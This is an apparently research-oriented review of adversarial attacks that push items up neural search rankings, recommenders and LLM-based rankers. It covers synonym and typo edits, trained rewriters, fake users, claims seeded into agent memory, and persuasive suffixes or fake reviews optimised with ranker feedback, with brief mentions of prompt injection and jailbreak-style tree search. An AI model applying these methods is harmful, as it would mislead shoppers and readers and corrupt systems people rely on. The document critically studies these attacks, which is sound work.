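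| Attack | MS MARCO: top ten from places 51–100 | MS MARCO: from the bottom five | TREC 2019: from places 51–100 | TREC 2019: from the bottom five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 1.2% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| IDEM | 32.1% | 8.3% | 63.9% | 26.2% |
| AttChain | 34.5% | 12.2% | 64.8% | 35.0% |
| EMPRA | 43.5% | 10.7% | 78.7% | 44.2% |
| CRAFT | 44.5% | 22.2% | 79.5% | 56.9% |

All the attacks did worse on MS MARCO, probably because of how Bigdeli and colleagues chose the test queries. They started with 1,000 queries and found strong enough sentences for 875 of them. They trained on 800 of those and tested on the other 75 plus the 125 for which they hadn't found strong enough sentences. Difficult queries therefore made up 62.5% of the test set, compared with 12.5% of the original set, so the TREC figures are a better guide to ordinary queries.

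CRAFT beat EMPRA by about one percentage point on passages that started in places 51 to 100, and by 11 to 13 points on passages that started at the bottom of the list.

It is harder to say whether CRAFT beats the simplest method, pasting the query, because Bigdeli and colleagues didn't test it. In the IDEM tests, which used the same victim model, pasting moved 86.9% of the higher group and 47.8% of the lowest into the top ten. The comparison with IDEM may also be unfair, because IDEM's TREC results are very close to its 65.3% and 29.1% with the independent surrogate. This suggests that it had a poor surrogate here too.

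CRAFT also needs a lot of feedback, because its training involves ranking many versions of thousands of passages. Bigdeli and colleagues say that the trained model no longer needs access to the victim, but their published procedure still has the victim rank every new candidate and keeps the best one. A publisher who couldn't get those rankings would probably get worse results.

CRAFT and IDEM usually work best when they place a sentence at the very start of a text, because these rankers give extra weight to the beginning. With the good surrogate, a smaller version of IDEM put 84% of its sentences there. Readers are also most likely to notice an odd sentence at the start.

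A language model can also write the entire page. In *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, a model prompted with a few harmful examples wrote misleading pages that outranked accurate ones for queries from TREC's 2020 and 2021 health misinformation tests.

### One edit for twenty queries

The attacks described so far tailor each edit to a single query. Liu and colleagues' topic attack looks for one edit that raises a document's rank for a group of related queries. They built 200 groups of 20 queries from MS MARCO and a log of Bing searches, and for each group they picked ten documents with an average rank between 95th and 100th out of 100.

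This attack also uses reinforcement learning. At each step, it tries to move the document past a competitor one to ten places ahead for every query in the group, and it receives a penalty if it fails for even one query. These small targets give the attack reachable goals while the document is still far from the top.

| Attack | Rose for all queries in the group | Average gain in places | Reached the top ten |
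|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, word importance averaged over the group | 15.3% | 16.9 | 0.4% |
| Topic attack, 50 synonyms | 40.1% | 27.8 | 1.5% |
| Five words from the queries at the start | 33.9% | 32.6 | 4.3% |
| Topic attack, five generated words at the start | 48.6% | 36.7 | 6.5% |

Even the best version mostly moves documents from the bottom of the list to the middle. Five words copied from the queries gave a larger average gain than 50 carefully chosen synonyms. Pasting the query also beat PRADA in the IDEM tests.

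Liu and colleagues trained and tested the attack on the same queries and documents. This setup is reasonable for a seller targeting a fixed list of searches, but it doesn't show that the edit would help with new searches on the same topic.

The gains also depend on how the search engine changes over time. After a simulated engine learned over four rounds to demote pages that rose more than 20 places, the synonym version raised only 12.8% of documents for every one of their queries. The average gain was 11 places, and 0.3% reached the top ten. When the engine instead lost documents over four rounds, which reduced competition, 8.9% reached the top ten.

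### Getting past the retrieval stage

Most of these experiments start from a fixed list of candidates, so they assume that the edited page would still be on it. But a synonym swap could keep the page off the list by removing a keyword used in the first stage of the search.

Many search systems now use dense retrieval for the first stage. As the survey by Liu and colleagues explains, a dense retriever embeds queries and documents separately. It embeds every page in advance and each query when it arrives, then fetches the pages whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. To get a page fetched, an attacker has to move the embedding of the whole page closer to those of the queries.

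Sentences written for one kind of model lose much of their effect on another. When Bigdeli and colleagues tried CRAFT's MS MARCO passages on an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding, the share of passages from the higher group that reached the top ten fell to 27.6%, from 44.5% on MiniLM. For passages from the bottom, it fell to 4.6%, from 22.2%. This still tested only reordering, because the embedding model sorted a list of candidates and didn't have to find the passages among the 8.8 million in the collection.

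Other attacks on dense retrieval plant new passages that the system will fetch for many queries. In their review, Bigdeli and colleagues describe one study in which a few planted passages had a strong effect, but passages made for one model rarely worked on another.

In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested an attack by someone who doesn't know the query or anything about the retriever, and can't try the retriever out. The aim is to hide a document, which might appeal to someone who can edit a public page such as a Wikipedia article. A language model first guesses what people might search for to find the document. The attack then adds ten tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of the text and uses a surrogate model to adjust them so that the document moves away from those guessed queries. At the same time, it rewrites the queries to bring them closer to the document.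 A document that stays far from the rewritten queries should also stay far from real ones.

Li and colleagues measured the share of relevant documents that each of seven retrievers placed in its top 50. Averaged over four subjects, this share fell most for Qwen1.5-7B, from 44.2% to 37.5% under the attack. For the other six, the drop ranged from less than half a percentage point, for Qwen3-Embedding, to about four points.

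The method does little to raise a document's ranking. In a small test, Li and colleagues reversed it to promote a randomly chosen economics document for unrelated queries, and the document's share of top-50 appearances rose from 0.23% to 0.60%. They don't expect the method to help an already relevant document rank higher.

In one comparison, Li and colleagues gave a language model the real query and asked it to write text that would make the document harder to find. The added text instead made relevant documents easier to find on all seven retrievers. On Qwen1.5-7B, the share of relevant documents in the top 50 rose from 44.2% to 49.4%. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model kept writing about the topic even when told to avoid it.

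## How far can a rewritten title or description raise an item in recommendations?

Changing three or four words in a product's title can get it recommended to five or six times as many users. But an average product starts with so few that it still reaches fewer than 3% of users. These gains come from experiments on stored shopping data in which the attacker could test every trial title on the recommender. Attackers who couldn't do this usually gained little, even when a large language model wrote the new text.

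Most of these attacks work at test time, when the recommender has finished training and only reads the new text. A few also change the training data, often by adding fake users, so the wording explains only part of their results.

### Synonyms, typos and words of praise

Zhang and colleagues attacked four recommenders, using Amazon data on beauty products, toys and sports goods. RecFormer and TALLRec rely only on product titles. P5 receives a user's ID and the title of one product. CoLLM works like TALLRec but also receives numerical information about the user and the product, learned from who bought what.

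Zhang and colleagues randomly chose 10% of the products in each category as targets and edited their titles in six ways. Two of these needed no access to the recommender. One added words of praise, such as "amazing" or "best", to the end of the title, and the other asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to make the title more attractive. The other four were attacks built for classifiers: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, DeepWordBug and PuncAttack, which inserts punctuation marks into words. The researchers kept these attacks' usual edits and greedy search but changed the goal to raising the item's exposure rate or predicted preference.

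The table shows exposure rates on RecFormer, counting users' top 50 recommendations.

| Edit | Beauty | Toys | Sports | Queries per beauty item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46% | 0.44% | 0.28% | none |
| Added praise | 0.39% | 0.44% | 0.24% | none |
| ChatGPT rewrite | 0.58% | 0.55% | 0.29% | none |
| PuncAttack | 1.65% | 1.24% | 1.14% | 73 |
| DeepWordBug | 2.13% | 1.60% | 1.49% | 47 |
| BERT-Attack | 2.71% | 1.38% | 1.37% | 209 |
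| TextFooler | 2.84% | 2.23% | 1.55% | 104 |

TextFooler's edits raised the number of users with the average target item in their top 50 from about 100 to about 640, out of 22,363. The target items had started close to average, since each of the 12,101 beauty products would reach 0.41% of users if all had the same chance of a place in a user's top 50. The average gain was only 2.4 percentage points, so more than half of the titles probably fell short of the five-point gain the search aimed for.

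Adding praise did not promote products, perhaps because a word like "fantastic" doesn't indicate which shoppers would want the product. Typos worked surprisingly well. On sports goods, DeepWordBug, which introduces typos, nearly matched TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, with fewer than half the queries. In one case, misspelling "People" as "ePople" in the name of a toy, "Little People Surprise Sounds Fun Park", raised the share of users who were recommended it from 1.1% to 7.0%.

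For the other three recommenders, these are the average predicted probabilities that a user would want the item, before and after TextFooler's edits:

| Recommender | Beauty | Toys | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5 | 8% to 25% | 26% to 52% | 35% to 43% |
| TALLRec | 6% to 17% | 55% to 71% | 4% to 11% |
| CoLLM | 23% to 39% | 38% to 58% | 58% to 66% |

The CoLLM figures come from a comparison with shilling, because the main CoLLM table in the paper repeats P5's results.

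A higher probability doesn't show that the item would outrank its competitors. TALLRec and CoLLM were also poor recommenders. Given one product that a user liked and one that they didn't, these models scored the liked product higher only 56% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A recommender that has learned so little about its users may be unusually sensitive to small changes in wording.

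The exposure rates above come from a general-purpose version of RecFormer. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on purchases from each category, its accuracy score for beauty products more than doubled, and TextFooler's exposure rate fell from 2.84% to 1.89%. ChatGPT's rewrites now lowered exposure from 0.43% to 0.36%. A real shop would probably fine-tune its recommender, so these figures are a better guide to what rewriting could achieve there. But fine-tuning doesn't guarantee resistance, since on a set of news articles TextFooler raised a fine-tuned RecFormer's exposure rate from 0.7% to 4.6%.

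Popular products gained more from the edits than obscure ones. TextFooler raised the exposure of the 150 most popular beauty products by 2.4 percentage points and that of the 150 least popular by 1.5.

### Title edits compared with fake accounts

Zhang and colleagues tried four shilling methods on the fine-tuned version of RecFormer, with almost no success. Exposure for beauty products was between 0.40% and 0.43%, slightly below the 0.45% without an attack.

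This comparison seems to have used 100 fake users, equal to about 0.5% of the real users in the toy data. Adding more increased exposure only slightly. With 1,000 fake users, one method raised exposure for toys from 0.42% to 0.48%, while TextFooler reached 1.73% without any fake users.

Fake users sometimes did better against the other recommenders. One fake-user method raised CoLLM's average prediction for toys from 38% to 50%, though TextFooler raised it to 58%. CoLLM may have been more vulnerable because it also learns from who bought what.

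### Would anyone notice the edits?

Zhang and colleagues call their attack stealthy, partly because the recommenders stayed about as accurate even with a tenth of the catalogue edited. A platform that monitored only accuracy would probably miss it.

Zhang and colleagues' other argument, that the titles keep their meaning, is much weaker. The four attacks changed between 2.2 and 4.3 words per title on average, which is a lot when a title may have only six. On a measure of shared wording where identical titles score 1, the old and new titles averaged between 0.45 and 0.73. They relied on automatic measures like this one and didn't ask shoppers whether the titles looked odd.

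Some edits would hurt sales. TextFooler changed the toy brand "Little People" to "Little Inhabitants", which raised the toy's exposure from 1.1% to 7.0%. But a parent who wanted that brand might not recognise the toy, and the listing might no longer appear in searches for the brand name.

The attack also needs far more feedback than a seller could get: roughly 230,000 sets of recommendations for a single beauty product.

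### Do the edits work on a different recommender?

A seller who can't query the recommender they want to manipulate could develop a title on another recommender and hope that it transfers. Zhang and colleagues tested this with titles produced by TextFooler. The table shows the results for beauty products, measured by exposure rate for RecFormer and by average predicted probability for the other two recommenders.

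| Recommender used to develop the titles | Recommender attacked | Original titles | Edited titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLLM | TALLRec | 15.9% | 21.1% |
| TALLRec | CoLLM | 21.6% | 27.3% |
| RecFormer | TALLRec | 15.9% | 14.9% |
| RecFormer | CoLLM | 21.6% | 20.6% |
| TALLRec | RecFormer | 0.14% | 0.04% |
| CoLLM | RecFormer | 0.14% | 0.06% |

The rewritten titles helped only when both recommenders used the same underlying language model. TALLRec and CoLLM both use LLaMA, while RecFormer uses Longformer, an older model. In the other four cases, the rewritten titles did worse than the originals. The pattern was the same for toys and sports goods.

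Three recommenders are too few to establish a general rule. TALLRec's prompt about each product is also almost the same as CoLLM's, so their shared language model may not be the only reason that titles transferred between them.

### Training a model to write descriptions

A typical word-swap attack keeps most of the original text. In *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024) instead trained a language model to write whole descriptions that rank well. Their attack, ATR, trains the small language model OPT-350M in two phases. The first teaches it the style of the shop's product descriptions. The second adds a penalty for each target item that a user would not see first:

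*L* = Σᵤ Σᵢ max(0, *R*ᵤ − *s*ᵤᵢ + *m*)

Here *s*ᵤᵢ is the recommender's score for target item *i* and user *u*, *R*ᵤ is the highest score any item gets for that user, and *m* is a small margin. This is a hinge loss like the one in PRADA, the synonym attack on search rankings, but it compares the target only with each user's top item. The model continues to train on ordinary descriptions at the same time to keep its writing fluent.

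The white-box version of the attack uses the victim recommender's gradients, while the black-box version uses a surrogate recommender and invented user profiles. Oh and colleagues describe a black-box attacker who sees only ranks, but their formula for training the surrogate uses the victim's predicted scores, which a seller wouldn't normally have.

They also tested a less compute-intensive variant for larger models. It shows Llama-2-7B a few of the small model's descriptions as examples and asks it to rewrite a new description in the same style. This is in-context learning, where the model picks up the pattern from its prompt without further training.

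The table gives the average rank of the target items on Amazon book data, where a lower number is better.

| Description | HybridMF | UniSRec | AMR | FDSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 543 | 552 | 549 | 550 |
| GPT-4 rewrite without feedback | 579 | 523 | 543 | 550 |
| ATR, white-box | 366 | 395 | 497 | 515 |
| ATR, black-box | 385 | 457 | 529 | 540 |
| ATR, examples in the prompt | 536 | 433 | 526 | 535 |

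Most of the gain came from training on the recommender's scores. On HybridMF, the first phase alone left the average rank at 551, while the second phase alone improved it to 398. GPT-4 writes much better than OPT-350M, but without feedback it made the ranking worse on HybridMF and helped only modestly on UniSRec. Rankings on FDSA were hard to improve, probably because it relies more on item IDs than on text.

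The ranks may overstate how well the attack would work in a shop. The target items were 1% of the catalogue, but they filled 9% to 11% of the places in users' top 20 before the attack. The ranking therefore probably covered only part of the catalogue, so the targets had fewer items to outrank.

Word-swap attacks did much worse than ATR, but the comparison wasn't fair because only ATR got feedback from the recommenders. Oh and colleagues ran the word-swap attacks against a BERT classifier that predicted whether a rating would be high or low, then gave the resulting texts to the recommenders.

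Five people each read 20 sets of three descriptions and picked the most realistic in each set. They chose ATR's description 32 times and the one by GPT-2, an older model, nine times, so they presumably chose the original about 59 times. Some rewrites also contained errors. In one, Llama-2 treated a book's author as its main character. Oh and colleagues argue that invented details matter less in an attack, since the attacker mainly wants to promote the item. That may be true for a seller who wants clicks, but customers may return a book that doesn't match its description.

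### Rewriting news headlines

News recommenders depend heavily on text because most articles are too new to have a click history. A slow search for the best wording is less useful for news because the story may be old by the time the search finishes. *LANCE* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a language model on earlier articles to rewrite new ones without further feedback.

First, GPT-4o rewrote 3,000 articles in different styles, moods and voices. The attackers gave each version to the recommender and recorded whether it entered the top of the ranking. They then paired successful and failed versions of the same article and trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer the successful ones. For a successful version *a* and a failed version *b*, the training loss is

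*L* = −ln σ(β ln(*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)) − β ln(*p*(*b*)/*p*₀(*b*)))

where *p* is the probability that the model would write that version, *p*₀ is the same probability before training, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write *a* and less likely to write *b*. The constant β, here 0.1, controls how strongly the model responds to these changes.

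The test used 300 other articles and three recommenders. NAML reads titles and abstracts, NRMS reads only titles, and LSTUR reads titles and topic categories. The table gives the average rank of the 300 articles.

| Text | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21,001 | 20,970 | 20,811 |
| GPT-4o rewrite without feedback | 22,193 | 22,901 | 22,241 |
| ATR | 20,604 | 21,182 | 21,013 |
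| LANCE | 18,125 | 18,677 | 19,375 |

GPT-4o's rewrites again worsened the articles' ranking on average. LANCE improved the ranking on all three recommenders, but most articles remained far from the top. On NAML, where it worked best, a reader's top 50 contained an average of 0.29 of the 300 target articles before the attack and 0.79 afterwards. This means the average target article appeared in the top 50 for about 0.1% of readers before the attack and 0.26% afterwards.

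Negative and neutral rewrites succeeded more often than positive ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues suggest that bad news makes readers curious and attracts clicks. But clicks on the rewritten articles couldn't have affected the results, because the recommenders had already been trained. The recommenders may have learned from earlier clicks to favor negative headlines, but the experiment doesn't test this.

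LANCE also transferred between recommenders. A version trained on NAML improved the average rank on LSTUR to 19,416, almost as good as the 19,375 from training on LSTUR itself. Transfer between NAML and NRMS was weaker. All three recommenders used BERT to read the articles, so these results are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that edits fail to transfer between different language models.

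It is less clear whether the rewritten articles remained accurate. GPT-4o compared LANCE's version of each article with ATR's version and a random article on the same topic, and most often chose LANCE's as closest in meaning to the original. This is a weak test because the closest of the three could still be inaccurate, and no human readers checked the facts. In the paper's example of this kind of attack, a headline about a study suggesting that moderate coffee drinking may benefit the heart becomes a claim that coffee "Can Save Your Heart!"

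### Imitating popular products

TextSimu, introduced by Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, rewrites a product's text to resemble that of popular products. It targets recommenders that represent items only by their text, without identification numbers. The attack works like this:

1. It finds the 50 popular products whose text is most similar to the target's and extracts keywords from them.
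2. Five agents running on GPT-4o mini, each with its own persona, rewrite the target's text to include the keywords and resemble the closest popular product. The model then merges their versions into one.
3. The attacker submits the merged text and checks whether the recommender shows the item more often.
4. The agents read the result and propose changes. They repeat this until the item does well enough or they run out of rounds.

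Nothing in this process checks that the new text is true.

TextSimu needs no fake users, but its edited text becomes part of the recommender's training data. The table shows, for tests on unpopular beauty products, the share of users who had an item in their top 50.

| Attack | RecFormer | UniSRec | MoRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| TextBugger | 0.14% | 0.10% | 0.06% |
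| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 2.94% | 1.03% | 0.46% |
| ATR | 5.88% | 3.14% | 0.87% |
| TextSimu | 7.42% | 5.11% | 2.81% |

TextSimu performed best, but the recommenders had little data besides the text. The beauty dataset had only about 1.5 purchases per user, and the office products dataset had fewer purchases than users. A recommender with more data about its users might be harder to manipulate.

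#### Why did TextFooler fail here?

Wang and colleagues conclude that traditional text attacks are "almost ineffective" against these recommenders because the edits are too small. This conclusion doesn't seem to cover Zhang and colleagues' version of TextFooler, which Wang and colleagues tested separately. It reached 2.94% of users in that test, and 2.84% in Zhang and colleagues' own test on RecFormer with beauty products.

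Feedback is a likelier explanation than edit size for why one attack did about 24 times better than the other, since both make small, word-level edits. Wang and colleagues describe Zhang and colleagues' attack as checking whether each edit succeeds and keeping those that do, but they describe TextFooler only as replacing important words with synonyms. If they ran TextFooler as designed, it would have picked words that fooled a classifier, which wouldn't necessarily promote a product. They don't state which model their TextFooler searched against, so this explanation is only an inference.

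The close match between 2.84% and 2.94% is partly luck, because the two experiments used different versions of the Amazon data, and Wang and colleagues attacked only unpopular items and trained the recommender on the edited text. Still, both experiments suggest that small edits can raise an item in recommendations when the attacker chooses them by testing the recommender.

### Small edits to film descriptions

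A retrieval-augmented recommender searches item descriptions for candidates, then uses a language model to rank them. In *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025) tried to promote unpopular films and demote popular ones in such a system. They told a language model to change at most 10% of each description by adding emotional words, borrowing phrases from other films, or both. The recommender then re-indexed the edited descriptions or retrained on them.

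They conclude that small edits are effective, but their figures don't support this. They report 18 comparisons between edited and original descriptions for promotion and 18 for demotion, covering different edits, recommenders and stages of the process. The films moved in the intended direction in nine of the promotion tests and only two of the demotion tests. In one of the best results, an edit improved the average rank from 7.0 to 4.7, but in another test the same kind of edit worsened the rank from 5.3 to 7.5.

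In the paper's example, the edit more than doubles the description's length, from 11 words to 25, and adds a sentence about rising above challenges.

### Promotion with an unknown prompt

Some recommenders give a language model written instructions (a system prompt) along with the user's purchases. CheatAgent, an attack from 2024, uses a language model agent to add disruptive text to this prompt. According to *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), CheatAgent aims to make the recommendations worse overall, not to promote a particular item. It would be of little use to sellers, who can't normally see or edit the prompt.

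Zhao, Wang and colleagues designed an attack called PUDA for attackers who don't know the target recommender's prompt. It uses a language model to generate several candidate prompts that could have produced the next purchase in each user's history. The attack tests these candidates on a surrogate recommender, combines and rewords the best ones, and repeats the process until they stop improving. The surrogate is trained on 20% of the real purchases and on the target's responses to a limited number of queries.

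GPT-4o then rewrites the item's title to resemble those of products that the surrogate often recommends. The new title has to keep the product's name and stay above a minimum similarity to the original. For example, GPT-4o changed "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" to "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz". This reads better than TextFooler's version, which replaced the brand name with "color". But it also adds "long-wearing" and a size, so it is an improvement only if those details are true.

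PUDA also adds fake users, numbering 2% of the real ones. Their purchase histories start with popular products and are designed to look natural while linking the target item to products that the recommender already tends to recommend. The victim model then trains on the new titles and the fake purchases.

These are the results for five very unpopular items in each dataset, measured by how often they appeared in users' top 50:

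| Attack | Beauty | Books | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.032% | 0% | 0.084% |
| TextFooler, no fake users | 0.016% | 0.059% | 0.106% |
| PuncAttack, no fake users | 0.024% | 0.066% | 0.127% |
| PUDA, with fake users | 0.093% | 0.066% | 0.164% |

PUDA nearly tripled the rate for beauty products, but the absolute gain was tiny. If the figures are shares of users, the items reached about 37 of the 40,226 users instead of about 13, and the attack used roughly 800 fake accounts. For books, inserting punctuation worked just as well without any fake accounts. Differences of a few dozen users could be partly due to chance, although Zhao, Wang and colleagues averaged their results over three runs.

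The victim and the surrogate also both used small Llama models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the attack would work on a recommender built on an unrelated model.

### Descriptions that spread through agents' memory

Some experimental recommenders represent each user as an agent with a memory written in ordinary language. After a user interacts with a product, a language model updates the memory to reflect what the user seems to like. In some systems, products have memories too, so one user's reaction can influence how the system presents a product to the next user.

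Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Virus Cascade*, first tested whether a planted claim would spread through such a system. They simulated 100 users and added one fake user whose memory contained four unusual phrases. The fake user took part only in the first round. By the fifth round, 38% of the 100 users had at least one of the phrases in their memories, compared with about 2% in a run without the fake user. The claim spread most among users who had a product in common with the fake user.

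A real attacker couldn't write directly into a memory like this. Their attack, VirusCascade, has to get the claim in through a product description and fake users' purchases. It works in two stages:

1. A language model reads the public pages of popular products and works out why people like them. It then rewrites the target's description to offer similar reasons.
2. A few fake users, equal to 5% of the real ones, buy popular products and then move on to the target through a series of plausible purchases.

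If the system records the fake users' reasons for liking the product in the product's memory, real users' agents may read those reasons later. The attack doesn't change the language model's weights, but restoring the old description might not undo it, because the claims could remain in other memories.

The table shows how often the target item reached users' top 20 recommendations for CDs and vinyl records in three systems that give the language model different amounts of information from memory.

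| Attack | AgentCF | AgentSEQ | AgentRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| Fake purchases, original description | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Rewritten description, random fake purchases | 13% | 20% | 14% |
| VirusCascade | 37% | 47% | 55% |

The rewritten description and the planned purchases worked much better together than either did without the other. However, every test of the rewritten description also involved fake users, so these tests don't show how far a seller could raise an item by changing only its text.

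The percentages also look larger than those for RecFormer because each user had far fewer candidate items. With only 100 candidates, a random order would put any one of them in the top 20 for 20% of users. Hao and colleagues don't report how often the target reached the top 20 without an attack, so the gain can't be calculated. The effect weakened when they increased the number of users from 100 to 500 but kept the number of fake users at five.

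VirusCascade has better evidence of stealth than most of these attacks. Twenty people each read 120 descriptions and marked those they thought were manipulated. They flagged 21.9% of VirusCascade's descriptions and 19.3% of the originals. They also rated factual consistency at 4.16 out of 5 for the rewrites and 4.31 for the originals, a difference that was not statistically significant. But these readers saw only the descriptions, while a platform could also check the fake users' purchase histories, which all end with the same product.

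## What works when a chat model writes the ranking?

Adding persuasive text to a product's description works better on a chat model than tuning individual words, especially if the attacker can see the resulting rankings and revise the text. The size of the gain depends heavily on the test. In one experiment, a product ranked last of ten rose to first place about 80% of the time, while in another, the best attack raised products by less than two places on average.

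### How a chat model ranks a list

An LLM ranker writes its ranking one token at a time, and each token depends on the whole prompt and on the part of the ranking it has already written. For a ranking *y* of *m* tokens and a prompt *x*, the probability is

*P*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁)

The prompt contains every product's description, so editing one can also move its rivals.

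*LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the model produces a single token. For example, if each product is labeled with a letter, the platform can sort the products by the probability the model gives each letter. Sellers can't see these probabilities.

The order of the products in the prompt matters too, as Huang and colleagues found for search documents. Most chat models process text from left to right, so they process the first description without any information about its rivals and the last one after all the others.

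*Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) measures this effect by shuffling the same candidates several times and comparing the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. The rankings A-B-C and A-C-B agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so their tau is 1/3. A low average tau means the ranking depends heavily on the input order.

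*Ranked by Position* (2026) tested which positions help by moving a film through every place in the input list without changing its description. For films poorly matched to the user, the average output rank differed by 3.09 places between the best and worst input positions, compared with 0.06 for a ranker designed to ignore input order. The best positions were near the start, but the first and last positions were worse.

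Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, assume a simpler pattern, in which every step down the input list makes a product less likely to come first:

ln *P*(product *k* comes first) = *f* − λ*k* + *c*

Here *k* is the product's place in the input, *f* measures how well its text suits the request, λ is the penalty per place and *c* is a constant. With the paper's example value of 0.3 for λ, the first product in a list of ten is about 15 times as likely to win as an equally suitable product in tenth place. New text for the tenth product would have to raise its *f* by 2.7 to make up the difference.

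The first position is best in only one of the two patterns, so the effect probably varies between models and prompts. Averaging the rankings from several shuffled lists reduces the effect, but requires running the model several times.

### Why attackers write new text instead of swapping words

Synonym attacks such as TextFooler rely on scores, which an LLM ranker doesn't return. Shuffling the input can also move a product further in the ranking than replacing one word with a synonym would.

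Unlike a synonym, new text also lets the attacker explain why the product suits the request, cite evidence, or compare it with the other products in the list.

The best evidence comes from Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, a comparison of methods for generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means editing one's own content so that AI search shows it more prominently. They measured normalised rank gain, the number of places gained divided by the largest possible number:

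gain = (*r*_before − *r*_after) / (*L* − 1)

*L* is the length of the list, so a gain of 1 means a move from last to first. In a list of ten, a gain of 0.1 is a little under one place.

Four of the rewriting styles that Nimase and colleagues tested mainly changed the wording, making descriptions more fluent, simpler, more technical or richer in unusual words. None of these gained more than 0.03 on any of four LLM rankers. Styles that added quotations, citations or statistics gained between 0.09 and 0.105 on the main ranker. The researchers didn't test a synonym attack like TextFooler, but these results suggest that adding content matters more than changing the vocabulary.

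The new text can replace the description or follow it as a suffix. A suffix leaves the original intact, but it can still add false claims or give the ranker direct commands, which is a form of prompt injection. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found such commands highly effective, but the methods below mostly rely on persuasion.

### Using the ranker's answers to improve the text

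In a feedback-driven search, one language model writes several pieces of promotional text. The attacker adds each one to the product's description, runs the ranker and records the product's rank. The writer model then revises the most successful versions, and the process repeats.

*Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) adapts Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a method for finding prompts that make chat models break their safety rules. Each text can lead to several revisions, so the search forms a tree. The model writing the texts is given earlier attempts, the ranker's responses, the product's scores and its own notes on what to change. After each round, the attack keeps only the texts with the best average score over two responses.

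In one example from Pfrommer and colleagues, the tablet with the lowest average score moved from the bottom half of the results to consistently ranking first. They suggest that stronger models might be even easier to manipulate, because these models attend more closely to the documents in their prompt.

Nimase and colleagues used these settings for TAP:

1. The writer model proposes three suffixes.
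2. The ranker orders the products twice for each suffix, with the input list in a different random order each time. The suffix's score is the product's average rank.
3. The attack keeps the five best suffixes at each level of the tree, and the writer produces three revisions of each.
4. The search stops after five levels, or earlier if the product reaches first place.

The search used an average of 74 rankings per product. Two rankings give only a rough score for a suffix, so some suffixes survive by luck. Nimase and colleagues limited this problem by measuring the final suffix over ten input orders.

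To run this search, a seller would need the ranker to process each draft alongside the rival products. They could paste the listings into a chat model, but the shopping assistant they want to influence may use different instructions or a different model.

### CORE's explanations and invented reviews

Jin, Zeng and colleagues designed an attack called CORE that usually needs only a few rounds of feedback. Its main version uses a generator model and an optimizer model:

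1. The generator receives the request, all the products and the target, and writes a case for the target.
2. The attack adds this text to the target's description and runs the ranker.
3. The optimizer compares the result with the ranking that the attacker wants. If the two aren't similar enough, it revises the text and the attack tries again.

The text is either step-by-step reasoning about the choice that concludes the target is best, or a review that makes a similar argument in the style of a customer who has bought the product.

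In the paper's example, a fake review of about 300 words praises an air fryer. The invented reviewer claims to have tested it for six months, says a spouse uses it every day and calls a rival's reputation "overrated". The rival's own listing may be in the same prompt, so the review can work both by praising the air fryer and by making the rival look worse.

CORE also has a version that searches without feedback from the victim model. It computes gradients on a surrogate, Llama-3.1-8B, to produce a short string of mostly meaningless characters.

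To test the attack, Jin, Zeng and colleagues built ProductBench, which covers 200 products in each of 15 Amazon categories. For each product, they ran an Amazon search, collected the top ten results and tried to promote the tenth. Without an edit, the tenth product never reached the top five of the model's ranking. With the best version of CORE, it reached first place in 80.3% of trials, the top three in 86.6% and the top five in 91.4%.

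The table shows how often the tenth product reached first place in the home and kitchen category.

| Ranker | Unedited | Meaningless string | Reasoning | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 33.0% | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 31.0% | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| Claude 4 | 0% | 34.0% | 83.5% | 82.0% |
| Grok 3 | 0% | 30.5% | 77.0% | 78.5% |

These models came out in 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since replaced them, so the rates may not hold for current rankers. The experiment also gave the models a prepared product list through their APIs, so it did not test a live shopping assistant, which might use other information or never retrieve the target.

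The reasoning version took 3.1 to 4.6 rounds on average and cost one to six cents per product. The manipulated reviews were harder to spot than the reasoning texts. Twenty people judged 18.4% of the reviews to be manipulated, compared with 62.1% of the reasoning texts and 12.0% of the unedited descriptions.

CORE also worked outside shopping. Its reasoning version moved the last of ten web passages from MS MARCO to first place 75% to 81% of the time. It did the same with travel itineraries 69% to 76% of the time.

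#### What happens on another model, or in another order?

In the main tests, the model that ranked the products also wrote the promotional text. When Jin, Zeng and colleagues wrote reviews with GPT-4o and tested them on other models, the first-place rate was 68.0% on Gemini, 67.5% on Claude and 58.0% on Grok, compared with 78.5% to 83.5% for reviews developed on those models. Much of the effect therefore carries over to other models, but feedback from the model that does the ranking still helps.

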